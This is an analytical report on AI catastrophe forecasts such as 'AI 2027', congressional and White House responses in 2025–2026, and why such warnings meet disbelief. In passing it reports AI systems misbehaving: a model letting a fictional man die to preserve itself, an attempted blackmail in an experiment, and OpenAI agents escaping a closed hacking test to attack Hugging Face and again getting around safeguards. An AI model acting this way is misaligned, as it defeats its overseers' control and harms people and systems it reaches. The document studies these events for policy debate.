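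The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had used the same method before. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post describing how AI might develop over the next five years. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the nonprofit AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had promised. Alexander thinks the first post got nearly everything right, though he lists some errors. For example, Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

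Alexander contrasts this approach with the usual gesturing at "broad categories of outcome". A story with dates commits its writers to claims others can check and gives readers particular events to argue about. But one successful post, graded by a colleague of its author, is weak evidence that the method works.

The date in the title "AI 2027" was easy to misread. According to Antena 3, Kokotajlo's team gave 2027 as the "most likely" time for AI to program fully autonomously, and some members expected it later. Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

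Even the most likely year for an event may have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 75% chance that the event happens later. A reader who knows only the title "AI 2027" would probably think the authors expected the event by 2027.

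### The vice president and the House hearing

Commentators connected a May 2025 interview with Vice President JD Vance to "AI 2027", but their accounts differ. Antena 3 reports that he appeared to refer to the scenario while discussing the AI arms race between the United States and China. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a prominent critic of the scenario, writes that Vance mentioned it by name (Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*). In July 2026 Axios' *First look* stated that Vance had read it.

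Few written scenarios reach a vice president, so Vance's reading of "AI 2027" is strong evidence that it got attention. That does not show he believed the forecast, and none of the three accounts connects his reading with a decision.

The next month, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing about AI. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), no speaker mentioned "AI 2027". The speakers discussed much of what happens in the scenario, but as part of the wider debate about AI risk.

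Four of the fourteen members who asked questions raised the possibility of AI acting against human control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from "The Matrix" and asked about an experiment in which an AI system let a fictional man die to save itself. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the plot of "AI 2027" when he asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research and development.

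Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified to the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China, for commercial and military advantage. He described the second, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared close.

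Jack Clark of Anthropic told the hearing that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. He wanted standard national-security tests in place within a year. But when Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether to worry about an AI system that had attempted blackmail in an experiment, Clark said no, because the companies study such behaviour and publish the results, so a listener could have left either worried or reassured.

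The reaction of Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, shows how fear of AI can turn into support for a race. He suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then said that the country had to win and asked whether putting computing power abroad was risky.

The bills that members promoted that day followed the same pattern. One would require companies to track where advanced chips end up, and another would bar the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill about the safety of human-level AI, but he had not yet introduced it.

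### A warning about control or a reason to race?

The plot of "AI 2027" can support opposite policies. Readers who think the theft of the American model is the turning point will want to guard the technology and stay ahead, but those who blame the arms race will want both countries to slow down, since each has a reason to hurry while the other is close behind.

The AI Futures Project's later work makes fairly clear which reading its members prefer. In July 2026 six authors, including Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, they want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly. Companies would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The six accepted that governments would probably not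 listen.

Marcus argues that the scenario helped the companies it warned about. He says such stories are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors pay more if they think human-level AI is imminent. He also claims that many of the essay's talking points appeared in Washington, and that the United States has built its whole AI policy around an unsound idea.

The argument about investors is plausible, but the claim about policy is overstated. The United States had restricted chip exports to China in 2022, more than two years before "AI 2027" appeared. A government that expected slow progress in AI could still want to keep the best chips from a military rival. The House committee exists to compete with China and had titled its hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", so it already saw AI as a race before any witness spoke.

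"AI 2027" may still have strengthened the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to reach it would likely be the superpower of the century. But he compared the contest to the Manhattan Project, so he could have drawn that view from history as easily as from the scenario.

### The date moves away and comes back

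Within a year of publishing "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project had pushed its forecasts back to the early 2030s for AI that programs autonomously and to 2034 for superintelligence. According to Antena 3, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story, and that the team's estimates had already been later than 2027 when it published. Other experts had also become more cautious. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, cited AI's uneven performance and the inertia of the real world.

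Marcus declared the scenario "officially" postponed. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was furious and felt he had been deceived.

If that is accurate, Krishnan's anger is better evidence of belief than Vance's interview, because someone who never took the date seriously would have little reason to feel misled. But a White House that opposes regulation also had reason to make the most of the change. His complaint is only partly fair, because the authors had said that 2027 was the most likely date and that some of them expected a later one, though they chose to put the earlier date in the title.

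On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecast again, in an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *2027*, on the blog The Random Archivist, reports that all six researchers now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They used the term for a system that can automate all coding and judge which research to pursue as well as the best human. One extrapolation gave a 65% chance of such a system by the end of 2027, with July as the median date. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the most informative evidence behind that assessment is not public.

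This was a stronger claim than the original title. In 2025, part of the team thought 2027 was the most likely single year, whereas in 2026 the whole team thought the event would probably happen by then. The milestones also differ, since autonomous programming, a superhuman researcher and superintelligence are separate stages. The authors recommended 2040 as a date but never predicted it. An official who remembered only "2027, then 2034, then 2040, then 2027 again" would think the forecasters had changed their minds more often than they had.

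Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but it is hard to do publicly when the work is named after the old forecast, because every revision looks like a retraction. Krishnan had already felt misled, so he had less reason to trust the group when it returned to the earlier date.

The new forecast is also conditional, so it will become harder to judge if governments slow AI development, just as Hansen's projection became harder to judge after the Montreal Protocol.

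### The incidents behind the autumn of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 officials also had real events to react to. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. By late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their systems had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Olson reports that most had caused no known harm in the real world.

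People can conclude from these incidents, without a model, that companies can lose control of AI agents. Any government action after July could therefore be a response to them rather than to a projection. The order of events helps to tell which, and so do the terms of each measure, as they did with the nuclear arms treaties.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it shows | Do the summer's incidents explain it as well as the warnings do? |
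|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 September | Jacob Coxon, who has just left Anthropic, warns that AI could kill everyone, and dozens of members of Congress call for action | Attention, and belief among some members | Only partly, because the calls came within three days of his post |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | A decision to talk | Yes, probably better |
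| 28 September | Chan and colleagues publish their paper on an intelligence explosion | Attention | Partly, because they cite the Hugging Face incident |
| 29 September | Companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | A promise by companies, with no new legal duty | Yes, probably better |
| 29 September | Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" | A decision about wording | No |
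| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping agree that humans should stay involved in military decisions | A stated belief, not in writing | Neither is needed to explain it |
| 22 November | Alexandr Wang of Meta warns about losing control of AI, and some members of Congress call for a ban | Attention | No, the calls quote the warnings |

### Coxon's post and the response in Congress

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at the company, publicly agreed with him.

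In the post, Coxon reported what his colleagues believed, not a model-based finding, and he offered no calculation for a congressional aide to check. He had lost money by speaking out, which was a sign of sincerity, and his former colleagues' agreement made it harder to dismiss him as one unhappy employee.

The timing suggests that the post prompted the response in Congress. The attack on Hugging Face had been public since July, but dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's warning. People had been giving similar warnings for years, however. Beall and Clark told the House committee much the same in June 2025 without prompting a comparable response. The summer's incidents may have made members more willing to listen, and an approaching election gave them a reason to speak publicly.

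The proposals suggest different causes. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bipartisan bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, even someone who thought an intelligence explosion impossible could see sense in that. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced later in September. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. This bill depends much more on the warnings, because a break-in by existing agents is not by itself a reason to ban systems that nobody has built.

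Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to House Democratic leaders. Lawmakers could support the committee without believing the warning that prompted it. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but supported the idea because a committee would save other members' staff the work of learning about AI.

None of this was yet a decision, and on 11 September Solender described Congress as at the "concepts of a plan" stage. That was almost fifteen months after Clark had told the House committee that standard tests should ideally be ready within a year. Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House was due to meet on four more days before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task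 for 2027, if they won a majority.

### Beijing, the paper and the White House accord

The agreement between Washington and Beijing came three days before the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the paper cannot have caused it. The two governments promised to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, which is a natural response to that summer's incidents. The channel would also be useful in an intelligence explosion, but neither government mentions that possibility in the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

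The two sides had agreed to a channel, but it was still not operational on 16 November. They relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the 28 September paper, as did Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta. Stan notes that they all wrote in a personal capacity. They warned that AI could outpace society's ability to adapt, that people could lose control of it, and that checks on power could weaken.

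Chan and colleagues used the Hugging Face incident as evidence alongside their projections. This made the paper easier to take seriously, because readers could see that AI agents had already escaped a company's control. It also makes the paper's influence harder to measure, because an official who read it and then supported stricter oversight might have been persuaded by the projections, the incident or both. The incident shows that control can fail with today's systems, but it isn't evidence about whether research will accelerate.

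The next day, executives met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A paper published on Monday is very unlikely to have produced an agreement that several rival companies signed on Tuesday.

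The terms also fit the incidents better than they fit the paper. A company needs better internal controls if its agents have broken out of a test. The external auditor resembles the independent evaluators that Chan and colleagues wanted, but a voluntary accord cannot impose the reporting duties they also called for. The president chose self-regulation, which the warnings had not called for, at a time when many people were asking him for legislation.

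The clearest decision to slow AI that autumn came from a company, OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models after its agents had again got around its safeguards. A company that has just seen its own system misbehave has a more immediate reason to stop than a government reading about a possible acceleration.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other official communications, as far as the law allows. Agencies do not have to change existing regulations or contracts. The order gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition for Congress to consider. Until the legal definition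 changes, the new term means the same as the old one in law, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026).

Trump's stated reason for the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" is that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. *Politico*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Both explanations could be true. If *Politico* is right, the warnings contributed to the order, but it made AI sound more attractive and did nothing to restrain it. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" before the order, so he may have wanted the change anyway.

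The new name, "super intelligence", already had a different meaning in the warnings. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded an advocacy group, says "superintelligence" refers to AI so far beyond humans that controlling it would be very difficult or impossible. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* quotes him and adds that today's best systems are far from that level. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the ethicist Simon Coghlan objects that the term exaggerates what current AI can do, and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls it "just marketing".

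Using "superintelligence" for both today's AI and a future kind causes confusion. Sanders and Casar want to ban the future kind, but in the government's new vocabulary, a "superintelligence ban" could describe a ban on translation software. When Wang published his warning in November, Common Dreams had to tell readers that he was not using the word in Trump's sense. VOA explains in its articles that "SI" is what people commonly call AI.

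The US and Chinese governments used different names for the AI dialogue they agreed to hold. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The White House's statement referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese State Council's version of the same passage called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments agreed on the content without agreeing on the name, so the name was not what made the agreement possible.

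American companies were divided over the new language. Jensen Huang of Nvidia adopted it, and Elon Musk said he would rename his AI business from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Sam Altman ruled out a new name for OpenAI, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ χαρακτηρίζει «εχθρούς» όσους επιμένουν στον όρο «τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (2026). Meta had called its AI division Superintelligence Labs since 2025, using "superintelligence" to mean a future goal.

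On 8 October Trump said that people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" were enemies. On 27 October he criticised *The Wall Street Journal* for using the term and promised to ban it in official documents "and everything else". The renaming order applies only to the executive branch, so it gives him no power to ban the term elsewhere. The renaming is the easiest step of this period to confirm as a government decision, because the order has a date and a deadline, but it did not require anyone to make an AI system safer.

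### After the election

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements after the talks mentioned the understanding.

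An unwritten understanding is evidence of what the leaders were willing to say they believed. It could have arisen without the recent warnings or the summer's incidents. The Pentagon issued rules for autonomous weapons in 2012, as Beall reminded the House committee, and generals have their own reasons for wanting to stay in command.

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced that it had signed a declaration with nine partner countries to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The United States had therefore put its promises about AI competition in writing, while the promise about control of AI remained oral. This does not show that Washington took loss of control less seriously, because it is easier to agree on a text with partners who want the same thing than with a rival whose compliance would be hard to verify.

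On 22 November Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI and urging the industry to depart from its "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress must pause advanced AI development and could not wait until 2027. Sanders used the essay to call on "the new Democratic majority" to pause development and ban superintelligence. He had already announced his bill in September, so his response doesn't show that the essay changed his mind. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should stop it.

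Meanwhile, Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that needed watching. He thus accepted in general terms the warnings' claim that AI could be dangerous, but rejected the kind of law proposed in most of them.

In early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development, which listed five things that AI legislation should include. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei also described steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. Congress had many proposals by then, but the Democrats who had promised to act in 2027 had not yet been able to vote as a majority.

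That same week, the US government responded more quickly to a different danger. The office of the national cyber director and two security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement did not require the move, and the details were still unclear. But the agencies were reacting to advances that had already happened, and they could recommend a replacement that already existed, as the ozone negotiators could by 1990.

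## Why do catastrophe warnings meet disbelief and backlash?

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". People who reject such a warning may suspect the motives of whoever gives it, repeat doubts spread by an organised campaign, or remember earlier alarms that came to nothing. Some have studied the argument and think it is wrong.

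### Who gains from the warning?

In the House's last week in Washington before the election, several Republicans told Fox News Digital that they distrusted the AI companies' warnings (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*). Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist who founded an internet company, saw "a false sense of urgency" in them. He said any executive predicting doom could stop the work at their own company, and concluded that "there's something else going on there".

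Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected that large companies wanted to use the government to suppress competition. Elkind (2026), in *GOP lawmakers smell something else behind Big Tech's AI doomsday warnings*, describes the same suspicion on Capitol Hill. A large company could gain from a law that restricts its own work if the required audits and safety reports cost smaller competitors nearly as much. OpenAI could pay easily, while a start-up might have to close.

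David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, suggested another motive. According to the L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), he told the companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic", because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This explanation depends on part of the warning being true, since a company has little reason to fear such claims unless its products could do that much harm.

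Knott's argument is harder to answer, but people who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. The American companies that accepted international limits on CFCs in 1986 had less to lose than their European competitors, but CFCs were still destroying ozone. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim independently. The motive matters most when outsiders cannot check, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

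One answer to Downing's question is that a company that stops alone gives up its lead while its rivals carry on. Coxon similarly told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". But a company can still stop despite competition, as OpenAI showed when it paused training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also postponed its public share sale until 2027, citing safety concerns. A company exaggerating the danger to raise money would be unlikely to postpone a share sale, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

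Some of the people who gave warnings lost money by doing so. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Jacob Coxon left after four, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. This loss suggests that he is sincere, but his sincerity is not evidence that AI could cause extinction. He also still has a financial interest in AI, because he owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead.

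The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sells no AI system and wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that building superintelligence with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". A halt would hurt the largest companies most, so Knott's argument does not apply to the institute. The institute depends on donors who share its fears, but it held this view long before there was a large AI industry to protect.

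Suspicion of the companies is also common on the left, where it tends to lead to the opposite conclusion. In Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future says people cannot trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but still believes the technology is dangerous and wants strict regulation. Truthout accuses the companies of seeking to regulate themselves, while Knott accuses them of seeking government rules that would crush their competitors, and both accusations can't be true of the same proposal.

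Most Americans seem closer to Greer than to Knott. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Distrust may even increase the concern, because people who think a company is dishonest have less reason to believe it will build a dangerous technology carefully. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

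Republicans in Congress were divided. *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), from the left-leaning outlet Raw Story, describes Republicans who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest companies that make it. But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Jay Obernolte of California, who chairs the House AI task force, wanted Congress to act before AI had "a Chernobyl moment".

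Others hesitated for reasons that had little to do with disbelief. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said the subject was too complex to legislate on by the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought AI needed a kill switch but doubted that Congress knew enough to write the rules. Dispelling suspicions about the companies would not have changed either man's position.

### The Marshall Institute

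In 1984 three physicists, Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington. They supported Reagan's missile defence programme and wanted to answer scientists such as Sagan who argued that it would not work. All three had distinguished careers. Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that James Hansen later directed.

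After Hansen's testimony, the Marshall Institute turned to climate. In 1989 its three founders published a report arguing that changes in the sun explained most of the past century's warming, and they presented their case to officials in George H. W. Bush's White House. The institute kept disputing climate science for more than two decades, in later years with some money from the oil company ExxonMobil.

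The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made this story famous in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Oreskes had reviewed 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003. *Merchants of Doubt Is an Anatomy Lesson in Uncertainty Campaigns*, Kiley's review of the film based on the book, calls the result a unanimous consensus. More precisely, none of the papers disagreed with the consensus, and about a quarter took no position on the cause of the warming. Oreskes then asked who the experts were who kept denying the consensus in public.

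Oreskes and Conway found that a few of the same physicists had also disputed the dangers of tobacco smoke, acid rain and CFCs. They explain this mainly by politics. The physicists had spent their careers opposing the Soviet Union and came to see environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. On this account, they attacked the science because it seemed to justify government control of the economy. They did not have to prove the scientists wrong, because a politician who already disliked a measure could delay it by saying that the experts disagreed.

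Jill Lepore, also a historian, linked the two disputes in "The Autumn of the Atom", a January 2017 New Yorker article about how arguments over nuclear weapons shaped the debate on climate change. In *A Note about Sources*, Lepore (2017) lists three works she used for the history of nuclear winter: *Merchants of Doubt*, Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* and an article by Matthias Dörries. Because she drew on their book, her article supports Oreskes and Conway less than a fully independent account would.

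Oreskes and Conway argue that Nierenberg used a 1983 National Academy of Sciences study of climate change, which he chaired, to play down the danger. His son Nicolas Nierenberg and two co-authors disputed this in detail in a 2010 article in a history of science journal, arguing that the study reflected what its committee and most experts thought at the time. A son is unlikely to be neutral, but other historians can read the committee papers in dispute.

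The documents in *Merchants of Doubt* are good evidence of what a few men did and why, but showing that they changed public opinion or a vote takes other evidence. The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) condemns the fossil-fuel industry's propaganda but calls the industry a "common boogeyman" in explanations of why governments failed to act. It covers the decade that ended in 1989, before most of the industry's campaign and before the Marshall Institute's climate report. The campaign cannot explain governments' failure to act in those years, though it may have done much to prolong it.

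Critics with a political purpose can be right about the science. In 1986 Russell Seitz, a cousin of Frederick Seitz, wrote in the conservative magazine *The National Interest* that nuclear winter was a politically driven exaggeration. Thompson and Schneider, who shared none of his politics, published their milder simulations the same year. Someone who dismissed all criticism of nuclear winter as propaganda would have missed a real correction. Similarly, climate scientists had criticised the RCP8.5 scenario for years before the White House did.

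### Alarms that came to nothing

The highest-ranking Democrat on a House committee, who had heard enough alarming predictions to discount new ones, told Solender that people who made "extreme predictions" like Coxon's usually damaged their own credibility. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump's use of the word "hoax" on similar grounds. According to Truthout, he told reporters, "We've all seen this movie before," and said that the media work themselves up and everyone says we will be dead in ten years. Johnson was rejecting a stronger claim than Coxon's, since Coxon had written that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade.

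Weather forecasters have studied for decades whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by the local false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. The most likely reason is that residents had stopped taking shelter. However, the study did not observe how people reacted, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that its statistics missed.

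For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn ran an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer advised them, giving some participants more false alarms than others. People who received many false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, but a small difference in the number of false alarms had no clear effect. This suggests that a few false alarms do limited damage.

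AI warnings differ from both cases. A town may receive several tornado warnings a year and soon learns which ones were right. Nobody can build a similar record for extinction forecasts, because no one would be left to check a correct one. The public record can therefore contain only forecasts that proved wrong and forecasts whose date has not yet come.

A missed date should count more against a forecaster who gave the disaster a higher probability. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the chance of a disaster by 2030 is 10% or 1%. If 2030 passes safely, the official's confidence in the 10% estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both estimates made a safe outcome very likely. If the higher estimate had been 90%, confidence in it should fall to about 9%. A forecaster who says 10% therefore loses almost no credibility when the disaster does not happen, provided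 that people remember the 10%. The title "AI 2027" gave a date without a probability, which is one reason the later revision to its forecast looked like a failure.

Scientists who issue warnings may also lose credibility if they recommend a policy, as Sagan did when he called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist. The mildest gave only information, while others urged action or a particular policy. The scientist was equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. None of the statements changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

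The result counts against the common advice that scientists should avoid policy altogether. It also suggests that people judge the particular remedy, since the two power-plant statements were equally specific but only one did damage. Scientists who warn about AI probably have some freedom to recommend measures, but a call to ban superintelligence might reduce trust more than a call for outside audits. Kotcher and colleagues did not test extreme predictions, which is what bothered the senior Democrat. Their participants also saw a single statement that nobody attacked, whereas Sagan and Coxon faced opponents from the first day.

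### Experts who reject the argument

Some of the people who know most about AI have heard the full argument and think it is mistaken. The explanations so far don't account for their disbelief, because those explanations only cover problems in how a warning is delivered or received.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, to find out where experts disagree. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including some the guest left unstated. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about the risk of human extinction, 193 in all, and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests resolved all their other disagreements.

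| Kind of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% | Could well-behaved AI systems limit the damage done by a harmful one? |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up? |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that allow no second chance? |
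| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% | Both sides in the example below think extinction unacceptable |

The guests mostly discussed facts, but their disagreements were mostly about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and reached the same conclusion, which makes the result more credible than the podcast alone would. A language model can misread an argument, though two people checked its work for a sample of thirty speakers. Fridman's guests are also not a random selection of experts.

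The low share for values is probably less general than it looks. Guests were arguing about how great the danger is, and people who agree on that can still disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines. A debate about a particular law would show those differences more clearly.

The examples in the table come from the study's comparison of Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can correct mistakes as they appear. He also expects defences to improve along with attacks. For example, if someone uses AI to manipulate people, he expects each person's AI assistant to filter out the messages like spam. He argues that new techniques spread quickly through the industry, so no single company or system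 would keep a decisive advantage for long.

Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. People would have to write the most complex software ever made without an error and keep it free of errors for a century or more, while the software rewrote itself. Nobody has managed this with any complex program. People can fix the fault and try again after a computer break-in, but nobody would be left to do that after an extinction.

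Each argument has a weak point. LeCun's examples of countermeasures come from dangers that people survived, and Yampolskiy says we can't count on surviving the dangers of AI. But Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. Nobody can guarantee that a nuclear power station will never fail either, yet engineers still make some much safer than others. To conclude that catastrophe is probable, Yampolskiy must also claim that a single serious error would be enough to cause it, which LeCun denies.

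The July attack on Hugging Face did not settle the matter. LeCun's side can say that the company detected the attack, the damage was limited and OpenAI has since strengthened its controls. According to the L.A. Times, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The two sides agree on what happened but differ in their forecasts of how quickly the next swarm will become more capable.

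LeCun also fears a different catastrophe. According to TVW, he told an interviewer that the biggest danger was "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will decide what information people see. Someone with that fear has good reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting a remedy that would give a few companies or one government control over AI. If self-interest does not refute Amodei's argument, it does not refute LeCun's either, even though LeCun spent years at a company that strict limits on AI would have hurt.

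Clearer wording would not remove this kind of disagreement, because someone who understands the feedback loop perfectly can still think that a shortage of computing power will stop it. Evidence can help, since forecasts can eventually be checked against events and researchers can test some causal claims. But the experts who spent months in discussion hardly came closer to agreeing. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about causes and forecasts may turn into conflicts of identity, which are much harder to settle with evidence.

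In September 2026, there were signs that warnings about AI were becoming a partisan issue. The Defense Department published a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism", a movement that many people worried about AI belong to. Trump listed the danger from AI, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments as hoaxes that Americans had been forced to endure. His supporters could take a side without having an opinion about computing power.

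## How can an uncertain finding be presented so that policymakers can use it?

Officials usually have to decide while the experts still disagree. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Better presentation can help an official see how much researchers know and which decision the finding affects, though it cannot remove the dilemma. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting uncertain findings, mostly on topics other than AI.

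### Words that stand for numbers

The IPCC gives its authors a scale of calibrated language, with seven main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for "likely" and "very likely" overlap, so an event with a 95% chance fits both terms. A reader who sees "likely" cannot tell whether the estimate was 70% or 95%.

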